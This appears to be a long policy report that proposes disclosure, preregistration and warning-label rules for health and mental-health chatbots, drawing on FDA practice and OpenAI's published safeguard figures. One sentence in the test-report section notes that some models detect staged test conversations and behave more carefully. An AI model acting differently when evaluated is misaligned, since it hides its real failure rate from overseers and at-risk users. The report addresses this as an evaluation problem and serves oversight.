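These findings are mostly about 510(k) summaries, which covered 97% of the devices in both large samples. They are poor evidence about the longer summaries, since Lin and colleagues' sample included only three devices that had gone through premarket approval. They show what happens when a manufacturer writes the document and the rule requires "a brief discussion". The FDA may have seen more than the public did.

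Reporting has improved in one respect and worsened in another. Lin and colleagues found that 19.3% of summaries since 2021 reported performance for separate demographic groups, up from 2.5% before, but the share reporting safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Drafters who want both kinds of results reported should make both compulsory.

Europe and Japan have similar gaps. As *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains, EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of device, so most AI devices have none. For *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) had to search company websites, journals and a European database for information on 14 radiology products in the next-highest risk class. They scored each product on 55 questions, and the scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a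 median of 29.1%. Only one product's documents discussed the potential harm from wrong predictions.

In Japan, manufacturers must supply a package insert. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the inserts for 20 radiology products. All 20 reported at least one measure of performance. None gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the patients in the tests of the software alone, and 16 gave only the number of cases in those tests. A hospital could therefore learn how accurate the software had been, but not whether the manufacturer had tested it on patients like the hospital's own.

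### Thin summaries and later recalls

If a thin summary is a sign of a poorly tested device, devices with thin summaries should be recalled more often. Windecker and colleagues counted the devices that their makers later recalled. The recall rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Clinical study in the public documents | Devices | Recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
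| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a reported study had almost three times the recall rate of the others, but the lack of a reported study may not be the reason. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. If scanner makers are also less likely to report a clinical study, that could explain much of the pattern. Older devices have also had more time to go wrong. Some recalls had nothing to do with the AI. Lin and colleagues list one for low battery life and two for lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, problems that no study of diagnostic accuracy would have predicted.

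The counts are therefore weak evidence that fuller summaries help outsiders anticipate failures. They do give a buyer some reason to treat a device whose documents don't mention a study as if it had none, since such devices fared about as badly as those with no study.

### What a safeguard test report should contain

The 510(k) regulation left too much to the manufacturer, so a rule for chatbots should specify each entry. A good starting point is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests for a very different danger, that an AI model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, and chose 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the threat, how the testers built and graded the test, how they got the best performance out of the model, the model's results, a human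 baseline or other comparison, and what the company concluded.

For each criterion, the standard sets a minimum and a higher bar for full credit. For example, a company must give the number of questions in its test. If it used only part of a longer test, it gets full credit only if it also explains how it chose the questions. This information has to be in the report itself. Under the standard, the report should also include any notable disagreement about what the results mean, much as the FDA publishes its panels' votes.

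The standard covers only how a test is reported, so a company can fully meet it by clearly describing a bad test. That suits a disclosure rule, because a legislature is unlikely to know which test of a crisis banner is best, but it can require companies to describe their tests well enough for a psychiatrist to judge them.

The standard needs some additions for advice-giving AI. A weapons test measures what a model can do, whereas a safeguard can fail either by staying inactive when someone is in danger or by activating when nobody is. The standard has no criteria for false alarms, conversation length, or results by language. The table below adds these and adapts several of the original criteria.

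| Entry | What the deployer should report |
|---|---|
| Product tested | The model version, the instructions, and which safeguards were running |
| Test population | Who wrote the conversations (users, paid volunteers, staff or another model), how the deployer chose them, and what share were at risk |
| Number and length | The number of separate scenarios and of conversations, with results by number of messages |
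| Graders | Who judged the replies, how often they agreed, and how often any automated grader agreed with people |
| Missed cases | The share of at-risk conversations in which the safeguard did not act as intended, for each kind of danger |
| False alarms | The share of other conversations in which it acted anyway |
| Uncertainty | A range for each rate |
| Groups and languages | The rates for each age group and language, with the number of conversations, or "not tested" |

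The entry on the test population matters most, because all the rates depend on it. Conversations that staff wrote to be difficult will produce more failures than ordinary use, while short, obvious ones will produce fewer. Some models can also detect that a conversation is staged and behave more carefully than they would with a real user, which makes the measured failure rate too low. A deployer can reduce this effect by using real users' wording and running the test through the ordinary product, and can check the results against a sample of real conversations. It should report any sign that the model detected the test.

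Some details should stay private, such as users' messages or a prompt that reliably produces instructions for self-harm. McCaslin and colleagues let a company withhold hazardous details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, which confirms this in the report. A deployer could do the same with a suicide-prevention charity or a university clinic.

### Missed cases and false alarms

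Suppose that one conversation in every 1,000 involves someone at risk of suicide. A classifier detects 90% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, 1,000 involve someone at risk. The classifier detects 900 of these and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about one in twelve.

In general, the share of flags that are correct is *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*a*), where *r* is the share of conversations at risk, *d* is the share of those that the classifier detects, and *a* is the share of the other conversations that it wrongly flags. When *r* is small, the false-alarm rate *a* affects this share more than most readers would expect. The table shows two other settings for the classifier, again for a million conversations.

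| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 999 | 47% |
| 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

Whether 9,990 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot only adds a hotline number to its reply, false alarms cause some annoyance, which most people would accept to reach another 90 people in danger. If a person reviews each flag for five minutes, the 10,890 flags take about 900 hours. If the company calls the police, even 999 false alarms would be worrying. A deployer should therefore report the false-alarm rate separately for each response that a flag can trigger.

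A company that reports only its detection rate can make that rate as high as it likes by flagging more conversations. One breast ultrasound product in Kikuchi and colleagues' review of Japanese inserts detected 100% of the cases with a lesion, but it correctly cleared only 2.2% of the healthy cases (its specificity) and raised false alarms in the rest.

The share of at-risk conversations in the test matters for a similar reason. Suppose the deployer tests the classifier in the first row on 1,000 conversations, half of them at risk. It flags 450 of the at-risk conversations and five of the others, so 99% of its flags are correct. The deployer could truthfully advertise the 99%, although only 8% of flags would be correct in actual use.

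### What a perfect test result shows

A safeguard that passes every test may still fail. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of passing 1,000 tests is about 5%, so a clean run of that length rules out only failure rates above about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 misses in every million at-risk conversations.

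After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. A deployer therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

At ChatGPT's scale, these small rates involve many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, that would have been 750,000 people a week. If each had one such conversation, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 2,250 failures a week.

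The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A reviewer of the Mount Sinai study pointed out that twenty versions of one scenario, with only the patient's race or sex changed, are closer to one test than to twenty. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios in 20 near-identical versions, the upper limit could be as high as 6%. The limit is also much higher for small groups. If 40 of the 1,000 conversations are in Spanish and none fails, the failure rate in Spanish could still be about 7%. A deployer that reports "no failures" for Spanish should have to state alongside it that only 40 conversations were tested.

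### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI has published more figures on its mental-health safeguards than the state chatbot laws would require. On 27 October 2025 it released a blog post and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which both compare the model's 3 October update with its August version. It published further figures in May 2026. The table compares both sets of figures with the entries above.

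| Entry | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product tested | Two dated versions of GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 Instant, for the tests across several conversations |
| Test population | Conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, plus estimates from real use | Conversations written to imitate high-risk situations |
| Number and length | More than 1,000 conversations for each of three topics; no message count with the score for long conversations | No number of conversations or messages |
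| Graders | Automated for the main scores; clinicians for more than 1,800 replies | Not stated |
| Missed cases | Scores before and after the update | Relative improvements only |
| False alarms | No rate | No rate |
| Uncertainty | No ranges | No ranges |
| Groups and languages | No results | No results |

The best feature of OpenAI's October figures is that they include unflattering results. On conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, the August version gave an acceptable reply only 27% of the time, and the update raised this to 92%. The addendum also shows small declines elsewhere, such as a fall from 93.3% to 92.5% on extremism.

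The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. This helps find faults, but it makes any new model look better by comparison. Suppose two models each fail in a random 10% of conversations. If testers keep only the conversations in which the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second scores about 90%, although neither is better. The update probably did help, because OpenAI also estimated that undesirable replies in real use had fallen by 65% to 80%. But it did not give the starting rate, so the remaining failure rate is unknown.

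The estimates from real use also cover only the conversations that OpenAI detected. OpenAI explains in a footnote that detecting a useful share of dangerous conversations means also flagging some harmless ones, but it gives neither rate. If the system tends to miss conversations in which people hint at suicide without naming it, the worst failures may be absent from both the "before" and "after" estimates.

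The choice of graders raises more doubt than the number of conversations. With 1,000 conversations, a score of 91% has a margin of error of less than two percentage points. But that score came from automated graders, and OpenAI did not publish how often they agreed with clinicians. The clinicians, who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, found smaller gains. On emotional reliance, they counted 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o gave. The automated score rose from 50% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97% for the new model, which implies 94% fewer undesirable replies. GPT-4o may have been better on this topic than the August version, or the automated graders may have been more lenient than the clinicians. Having both kinds of grader judge the same replies would have settled the question.

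The clinicians' agreement with one another, 71% to 77%, is also less impressive than it sounds, because two people can agree by chance. Two clinicians who each approve 80% of replies at random will agree 68% of the time. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For 74% agreement, the corrected figure is (74 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the clinicians had approved half the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and the corrected figure 0.48. OpenAI described the reliability as fair, but readers need the approval rate to check that.

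The two October documents also give different figures for the August version. In the blog post, OpenAI put it at 77% on conversations about suicide and self-harm. In the addendum, it scored 87.4% and 80.5% on the two self-harm categories. No average of those two figures could be as low as 77%, so the documents probably describe different tests or different grading rules. A journalist who quoted one and a hospital that relied on the other would disagree about the same model. A rule could prevent this by requiring a name and version number for every test.

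Like HealthBench, these tests score only the model's written replies, so no one could have used the October figures to predict the faulty crisis banner in ChatGPT Health three months later.

The figures from May 2026 are less informative because OpenAI gave no starting rates. Besides the 50% improvement in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, it reported a 16% improvement in long conversations about harming others. For warning signs spread over several conversations, it reported improvements of 39% and 52%.

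OpenAI did give absolute scores for its safety summaries, the notes that ChatGPT keeps about earlier warning signs. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had a trivial slip, or that about five in six were perfect and the rest were badly wrong, for instance by recording a suicide threat the user never made. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't make everyday replies worse, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT treats someone as suicidal when they are not.

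A company will sometimes have good reason to replace a test, especially once its models have learned to pass it. The rule could allow this if the company runs the old and new tests once on the same version of the product and publishes both scores.

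## Registering tests in advance, as drug trials are

A deployer could complete every entry in a test report honestly and still mislead readers by running several tests and reporting only the best one. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials, and its main remedy was the trial registry, which records a study's plan before the study starts.

### What the journals left out

A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the agency, whatever the results. Researchers can therefore use the FDA's reviews to check what medical journals published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

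| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published, in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Judging by the published articles, 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the full data. The researchers could not tell whether companies had held back the missing articles or editors had rejected them.

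*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a study of 105 antidepressant trials that include these 74, found ten negative trials that were published as positive. The articles left out unfavourable outcomes, or swapped the primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether the drug worked, for a secondary one that looked better. Readers could not have detected the swap without the FDA's reviews.

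### What researchers have to register

A registry entry lists the study's purpose and design, who can take part, where it will run, and its primary and secondary outcomes. This makes it harder to hide a trial or switch its outcomes without anyone noticing.

The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it until medical journals made registration a condition of publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced this rule for its member journals in 2004. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) describes the rule as requiring any trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 to register before enrolling its first participant. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

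In 2007, Congress required many trials to be registered and added a public database of results. Results are due within a year of primary completion (Clinical Leader, 2026), the date on which researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. The results rule had no force until much later. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an online tracker from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, dates its effective start to trials whose results were due after January 2018.

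### Whether registration changed the results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements in heart research, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

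Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so their researchers could have claimed success if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards. This is better evidence for registration than the fall from 57% to 8%, which has several other possible explanations.

Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one alternative explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos barely changed. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. In addition, the start dates that Kaplan and Irvin list show that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the registry opened. Many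 of these must have registered partway through, so registration cannot have constrained them from the beginning.

Reporting of antidepressant trials improved too. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% of the negative trials of older drugs, which the follow-up classified slightly differently from the original study. The researchers thought the new rules had played a major part, but accepted that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had the same effect without the rules.

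In their list of trials, eight of the 15 negative trials had a registry number, and journals accurately reported six of those. Of the seven without a number, journals accurately reported one and never published the other six. The groups are small, and five of the seven trials without a number tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could explain most of the difference.

The other two registered trials show how authors can get around a registry. Both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither found a significant benefit. They appeared in print only as a single pooled analysis, which handled dropouts differently from the main analysis the FDA had reviewed. The pooled result was significant and appeared in the abstract, while the separate results began on the fifth page of the results section.

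Studies of other treatments give weak evidence of the same pattern. Dechartres and colleagues found that trials registered late or never tended to report larger benefits than trials of the same treatment registered on time, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of trials after knee replacement, also found larger effects in trials that had not registered in advance. Those trials were more prone to bias in other ways, so careful researchers may simply be more likely to register. But according to Dechartres and colleagues, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) found that registered and unregistered trials of cancer drugs were equally likely to favour the new drug.

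Registration probably reduces selective reporting, but none of these studies can show by how much. Late registration may have weakened the effect. Of the 225 registered trials that Dechartres and colleagues found, only 74 were registered before or within a month of starting, and 54 were registered after researchers had collected the final data on the primary outcome, when they could already have known the result.

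### Missing results in 2026

Many researchers still do not post their results. In April 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of studies that were past their deadline and very likely covered by the law had no results in the registry. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*. Europe may be doing worse. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that only 48% of results there met the legal deadline and that the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the American one doesn't count late results as missing.

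The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, found no sign of a fine in the previous five years. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. In October, after that count, the agency sent letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

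A public registry is useful even when the regulator does little, because outsiders can count the tests with missing results. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built its tracker to list trials with overdue results by sponsor, because the FDA does not publish such a list. Nobody could build a similar tracker for chatbot safeguards, because companies do not have to announce their tests in advance.

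### Ten tests and one published result

Suppose that a crisis banner fails to appear in 5% of the conversations in which it should. The deployer tests it on 100 such conversations, and the expected result is five failures. The chance of two failures or fewer is

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95^98 ≈ 0.118,

where the three terms are the chances of no failures, one failure and two failures. A single lucky result is therefore fairly unlikely. But if the deployer runs ten separate sets of 100 conversations, the chance that at least one set has two failures or fewer is 1 − (1 − 0.118)^10, or about 72%. With 20 sets it is 92%.

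The deployer could then publish a failure rate of 2% or less, and every statement in its report about that set would be true. Giving a range would help a little. For two failures in 100, the range is about 0.2% to 7%, which includes the true 5%, though most readers will remember the 2%. If the deployer had to report all ten sets, readers would see about 50 failures in 1,000 conversations and could estimate the true rate fairly closely.

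Test results can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. A product team can always find a reason to discount bad results, such as new graders or conversations that seemed unrealistic, but it is less likely to look for one when the results are good.

Repeating a test is also far cheaper for AI than for drugs. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) points out that another run takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas the cost of recruiting people limits how often researchers can try again. She tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying details such as the model, its instructions and the wording of the questions. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and others showed the reverse. Tests of safeguards may be less sensitive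 to such details, but a deployer makes many of the same choices.

Outsiders can't tell whether companies select their safeguard results in this way. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, examined recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the companies chose the tests they reported or whether they ran others.

### Proposals for AI

PREP-Eval is a step-by-step protocol for registering an AI test. The evaluators state the purpose of the test, choose a method, decide how they will analyse the results, and file the plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect any data. They can change the plan later, but their final report must explain each departure from it. The protocol also separates tests that guide development from those reserved for the finished product. Running ten test sets and repairing the banner between them is a legitimate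 part of development, but a team misleads people if it presents one of those sets as the test of the finished product.

Vaccaro's template requires more detail. Researchers must give the exact version of the model, the full text of its instructions, and the rules for handling refusals and garbled replies. They must also disclose their pilot tests, including how many versions of the instructions they tried. A deployer who answered truthfully would have to reveal the other nine sets.

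In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present an online system that collects published test results in a common format and shows readers what is missing. Their framework includes preregistration but leaves the plans themselves to separate registries, because they did not want to burden evaluators with entries that can rarely be filled in from published reports. The system has a field for a link to a registered plan, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks. It may have missed a few plans, since it draws mostly on existing databases.

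Their data also show why AI needs registration more than one would guess from the size of the problem in medicine. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Turner and colleagues could compare the journals with the FDA's files, but a reader of a system card usually has nothing to compare it with.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a registry of the most powerful models. Developers would file details such as size, training data and test results before releasing a model, and would check each entry twice a year. This would help governments keep track of who is building what. But developers would file results rather than test plans, so a developer could still run ten tests and enter only the best result. Checking entries twice a year is also too infrequent for a product that changes as often as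 ChatGPT.

The main objection to all such plans is that a company could run the test first and register it afterwards. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, note that a clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registration, before the first patient receives treatment, while research on language models has none. They also raise the worry that registration would burden honest researchers while others could evade it.

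Using test conversations that the company has not seen would partly address this problem. Registration can also help people who don't intend to cheat. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), machine-learning researchers used a registration template in a practice exercise. Without it, several might have overestimated their models' accuracy.

A legislature would probably have to make registration compulsory. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that AI conferences and journals do not require it, and a company that publishes its own system card does not need a journal. Hospitals and school districts could take over some of the editors' role by ignoring any test result without a registration number.

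### What a deployer would file

The following invented example shows what the six-person firm would file before testing whether the sleep-coaching app refers people in crisis to the 988 hotline.

| Entry | What the firm files |
|---|---|
| Main result | The share of at-risk conversations in which the app's next reply does not give the 988 number |
| Other results | The same share in conversations of more than 20 messages; how often the number appears in ordinary conversations about sleep |
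| Product | The version due for release on 1 March 2027, with its instructions and filters |
| Conversations | 400 at-risk and 400 ordinary ones, written by a suicide-prevention charity, which keeps them until the day of the test |
| Grading | Software looks for the number, and a person reads every reply without it |
| Exclusions | If the connection fails, the firm repeats the conversation once. A second failure counts as a miss. |
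| Earlier tests | Three sets of 100 at-risk conversations in January 2027, with nine, six and two misses. The firm rewrote its instructions after the first set. |
| Threshold | The firm will delay the release if the app misses more than 3% |
| Results due | The day of release |

The filing names one main result so that the firm cannot promote whichever of the three looks best. The list of earlier tests helps a reader judge how far to trust the final one. The new instructions could explain the fall from nine misses to six, but the firm disclosed no change before the fall from six to two, so that second fall may be luck. If the app then misses 5% of the 400 new conversations, a reader will know that the charity's choice of examples may not be the cause.

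The firm sets its own threshold and could choose a lenient one. But it has to publish it before it knows the result, which makes it awkward to declare 8% acceptable afterwards.

Registration cannot make a company test for a risk it has overlooked, as OpenAI overlooked sycophancy. Readers need the list of untested risks to find such gaps.

### Frequent updates

A drug stays the same during its trial and for years afterwards, so waiting a year for results is tolerable. A chatbot may have changed several times by then, which is why its test results should be due on the day of release. But requiring a new filing for every update would create a lot of paperwork and could do harm. If OpenAI had needed to register a test before withdrawing its sycophantic update, people would have used the faulty version for longer.

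A standing plan would avoid most of this. The deployer would register a test once, repeat it on each new version, and file again only when it changed the test. For an urgent repair, the deployer could release the new version immediately and post the results within a few days.

Another advantage of a standing plan is that nobody can adjust a test to suit a model that does not exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied researchers who keep adjusting an AI model's settings until it gives the answer they want. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model had to identify AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which people had presumably written. When a set of instructions produced a false finding on one model, they tried it on the next model released. The false finding disappeared in 73.9% of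 cases on the peer-review task and 72.7% on the other. They then registered their experiment and waited for a new model. Six of the seven sets of instructions that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not do so on the new one.

This protection would work well for the sleep-coaching firm, which rents its model and has no influence over the next version. It would work less well for OpenAI, which could train its next model to pass the registered test. A large developer therefore needs new test conversations each time, of the same kind and difficulty, supplied by someone outside the company.

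### Sealed plans and delayed publication

Publishing the test conversations in advance would spoil the test. The conversations could end up in the training data of later models, which would then pass without being any safer. Even an honest company may not notice that this has happened.

The deployer could publish the plan but seal the conversations. One way is to publish a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the file that holds the conversations. Anyone who later gets the file can recalculate the code, and if a single word has changed, the codes will not match. The hash proves that the file existed by the time the hash was published, without revealing its contents.

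But even with a hash, a deployer could run the test before sealing it, or seal ten different tests and open only the one that went well. The registry would have to number every filing, show it publicly from the first day, and mark it overdue if no result followed. The deployer could withdraw a test only by giving a public reason.

If the company holds the sealed conversations, sealing protects the test from other developers but not from the company's own engineers. A charity, university or regulator could instead write a large collection and draw a random sample for each test. The company would see each sample during the test, since the conversations pass through its systems, so the outside body would have to retire those conversations afterwards and keep adding new ones. That costs money, but several deployers could share a collection.

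Retired test conversations should become public, perhaps within a year, except for the few that would help someone obtain instructions for self-harm. Outsiders could then judge whether the test had been too easy. Some companies will ask to keep the whole filing confidential, and PREP-Eval allows private registration. Confidentiality would be a mistake for safeguards that the public relies on. The FDA had the results of all 74 antidepressant trials in its files, while doctors who relied on the journals saw a much more favorable selection.

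## Warning users, as drug labels do

Test reports and registered plans won't reach someone asking a chatbot about chest pain. Drug regulators have to warn patients as well as inform experts, and researchers have measured the effects of some of their warnings.

### How a drug label is built

A US drug label, which the manufacturer drafts and the FDA approves, has 17 sections in a fixed order. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes such labels as long and hard to navigate, although doctors at least learn the layout in training. The table covers the parts that matter most for warnings, plus the Medication Guide, a separate sheet for patients. The last column gives invented counterparts for the sleep-coaching app.

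| Part | What it holds | Counterpart for the app |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | The gravest risks, usually of death or serious injury, in a black border at the top | The app sometimes fails to give a crisis number to a suicidal user |
| Indications | The conditions the FDA has approved the drug to treat | Improving the sleep habits of healthy adults |
| Contraindications | Patients who should not take the drug, because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | Anyone who stops breathing during sleep |
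| Warnings and precautions | Other serious risks, and what the doctor should do about them | The app may overlook a clash between two medicines, so ask a pharmacist |
| Adverse reactions | Side effects, usually with their frequency | How often the app gave each kind of harmful advice in tests |
| Medication Guide | Serious risks in plain language, handed over at the pharmacy | A screen that users see before their first conversation |

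The FDA requires a warning once there is reasonable evidence, even without proof, that a drug causes harm. The same standard would suit chatbots. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on too few emergencies to give a reliable failure rate, but their results on asthma would have justified warning users about it.

FDA-approved drug labels can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of Zometa, which treats high calcium levels in cancer patients. Its label warned that an unapproved 8 mg dose harms the kidneys, but omitted the fact that deaths rose from 19% to 33% at that dose.

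Medication Guides concentrate on harms but rarely help patients rank them. The guide for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors also prescribe for depression, listed akathisia, a severe restlessness, alongside headache and nausea. In the depression trials, 25% of patients on Abilify had akathisia, compared with 4% on placebo. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is even less useful, because it doesn't distinguish a misspelt name from a missed heart attack.

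### Labels for health AI

In 2024 Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University proposed "responsible use" labels for AI in healthcare, modelled on drug labels. According to *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Eva, 2024), each label would cover approved and unapproved uses, side effects, warnings, specific populations, adverse reactions, completed studies and the algorithm's "ingredients".

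In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi says a label should state when and where the training data came from, since a model trained in one place tends to do worse in another. That helps less with a generative model, which people can use for almost anything, so its label should also state which uses have been evaluated. For example, if a developer has tested a model for turning doctors' notes into billing codes, the label could disclose that it overbills for some conditions, and a hospital would know not to use it to decide who sees a specialist. Developers and deployers would write the first version, and government agencies could check it before the tool went into use. Ghassemi also expects the requirement to make developers more careful, because they wouldn't want to disclose, for example, that they had trained a model only on conversations with men.

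The proposal is for tools in healthcare settings, where a professional can read the label. A chatbot that anyone can open has no prescriber, so users have to check the warnings against their own medical history, as a doctor does with a drug's contraindications. A man who doesn't know he has sleep apnea will ignore a warning for people with that condition. Unlike a paper label, the app could ask whether he snores heavily and wakes up gasping, and tell him to see a doctor if he says yes.

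A chatbot also has no fixed dose. The nearest equivalent is the length of the conversation, but the user controls that, and nobody has established a safe limit. A deployer could still state the length of the longest conversation it has tested and display a notice when a user exceeds it.

A chatbot also changes far more often than a pill, so any warning that contains a number needs a date and a model version. When the model changes, the deployer should withdraw the number until it has repeated the test.

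### The drug facts box

The best evidence that a short label can help comes from the drug facts box, a one-page summary that Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed. Its main feature is a table comparing outcomes for people who did and didn't take the drug. The box for Abilify shows that an extra 11% of patients with depression improved substantially, while an extra 21% developed akathisia.

Schwartz and Woloshin tested the drug facts box in several randomised trials. In two of these trials, they and H. Gilbert Welch replaced the usual small print in advertisements with the box. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* reports that the two trials included 231 and 219 adults, and Dartmouth Medicine gives the main result of the second. A later trial of 2,944 people compared boxes with and without a short explanation of what the evidence could show.

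| What participants had to do | With the box or explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two heartburn drugs | 68% | 31% |
| Identify how much a heart drug reduced the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |
| Choose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol | 71% | 59% |
| Choose an older drug over an equally effective new one | 53% | 34% |

In the heart-drug trial, 65% of the people who saw the ordinary advertisement overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. Advertisements can easily encourage such errors. Schwartz and Woloshin describe one claiming that Lipitor cut the risk of stroke by "nearly half", which meant a fall from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years.

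These trials measured understanding and hypothetical choices, not health, and the participants were calm enough to fill in a survey. The two researchers also disclosed a financial interest in a company, Informulary. But other evidence supports their findings. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports a separate randomised survey that compared facts boxes with standard leaflets and found that people better understood which symptoms the drug caused when they read the alternative formats.

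Congress and the FDA's own advisers urged the agency to consider the drug facts box. In 2013 Schwartz and Woloshin complained that the agency wanted another three to five years to study the idea. Thirteen years later, Wang and colleagues, including Woloshin, still describe a system in which the information sheet for patients leaves out how well the drug works.

A chatbot's box would need the same two columns, one for people who used the chatbot and one for people who did what they would have done without it. Bean and colleagues' trial shows that this comparison is feasible. In a box based on that trial, the most useful line for a patient would be that people with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people without one.

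### The antidepressant warning

A facts box helps people compare options, while a boxed warning is meant to change what they do about a single danger. The boxed warning on antidepressants shows that a warning's effect can differ greatly from what was intended.

In October 2004, after a year of advisories, the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It extended the warning to young adults in 2007. The FDA based the original warning on 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Pies, 2026) gives the rates of suicidal thoughts or behaviour as 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, though most trials had excluded actively suicidal patients. The FDA wanted doctors to keep treating young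 patients but watch them more closely.

*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used the records of 11 health plans from 2000 to 2010 to compare what happened after the warnings with what earlier trends predicted. The table shows the differences in the second year.

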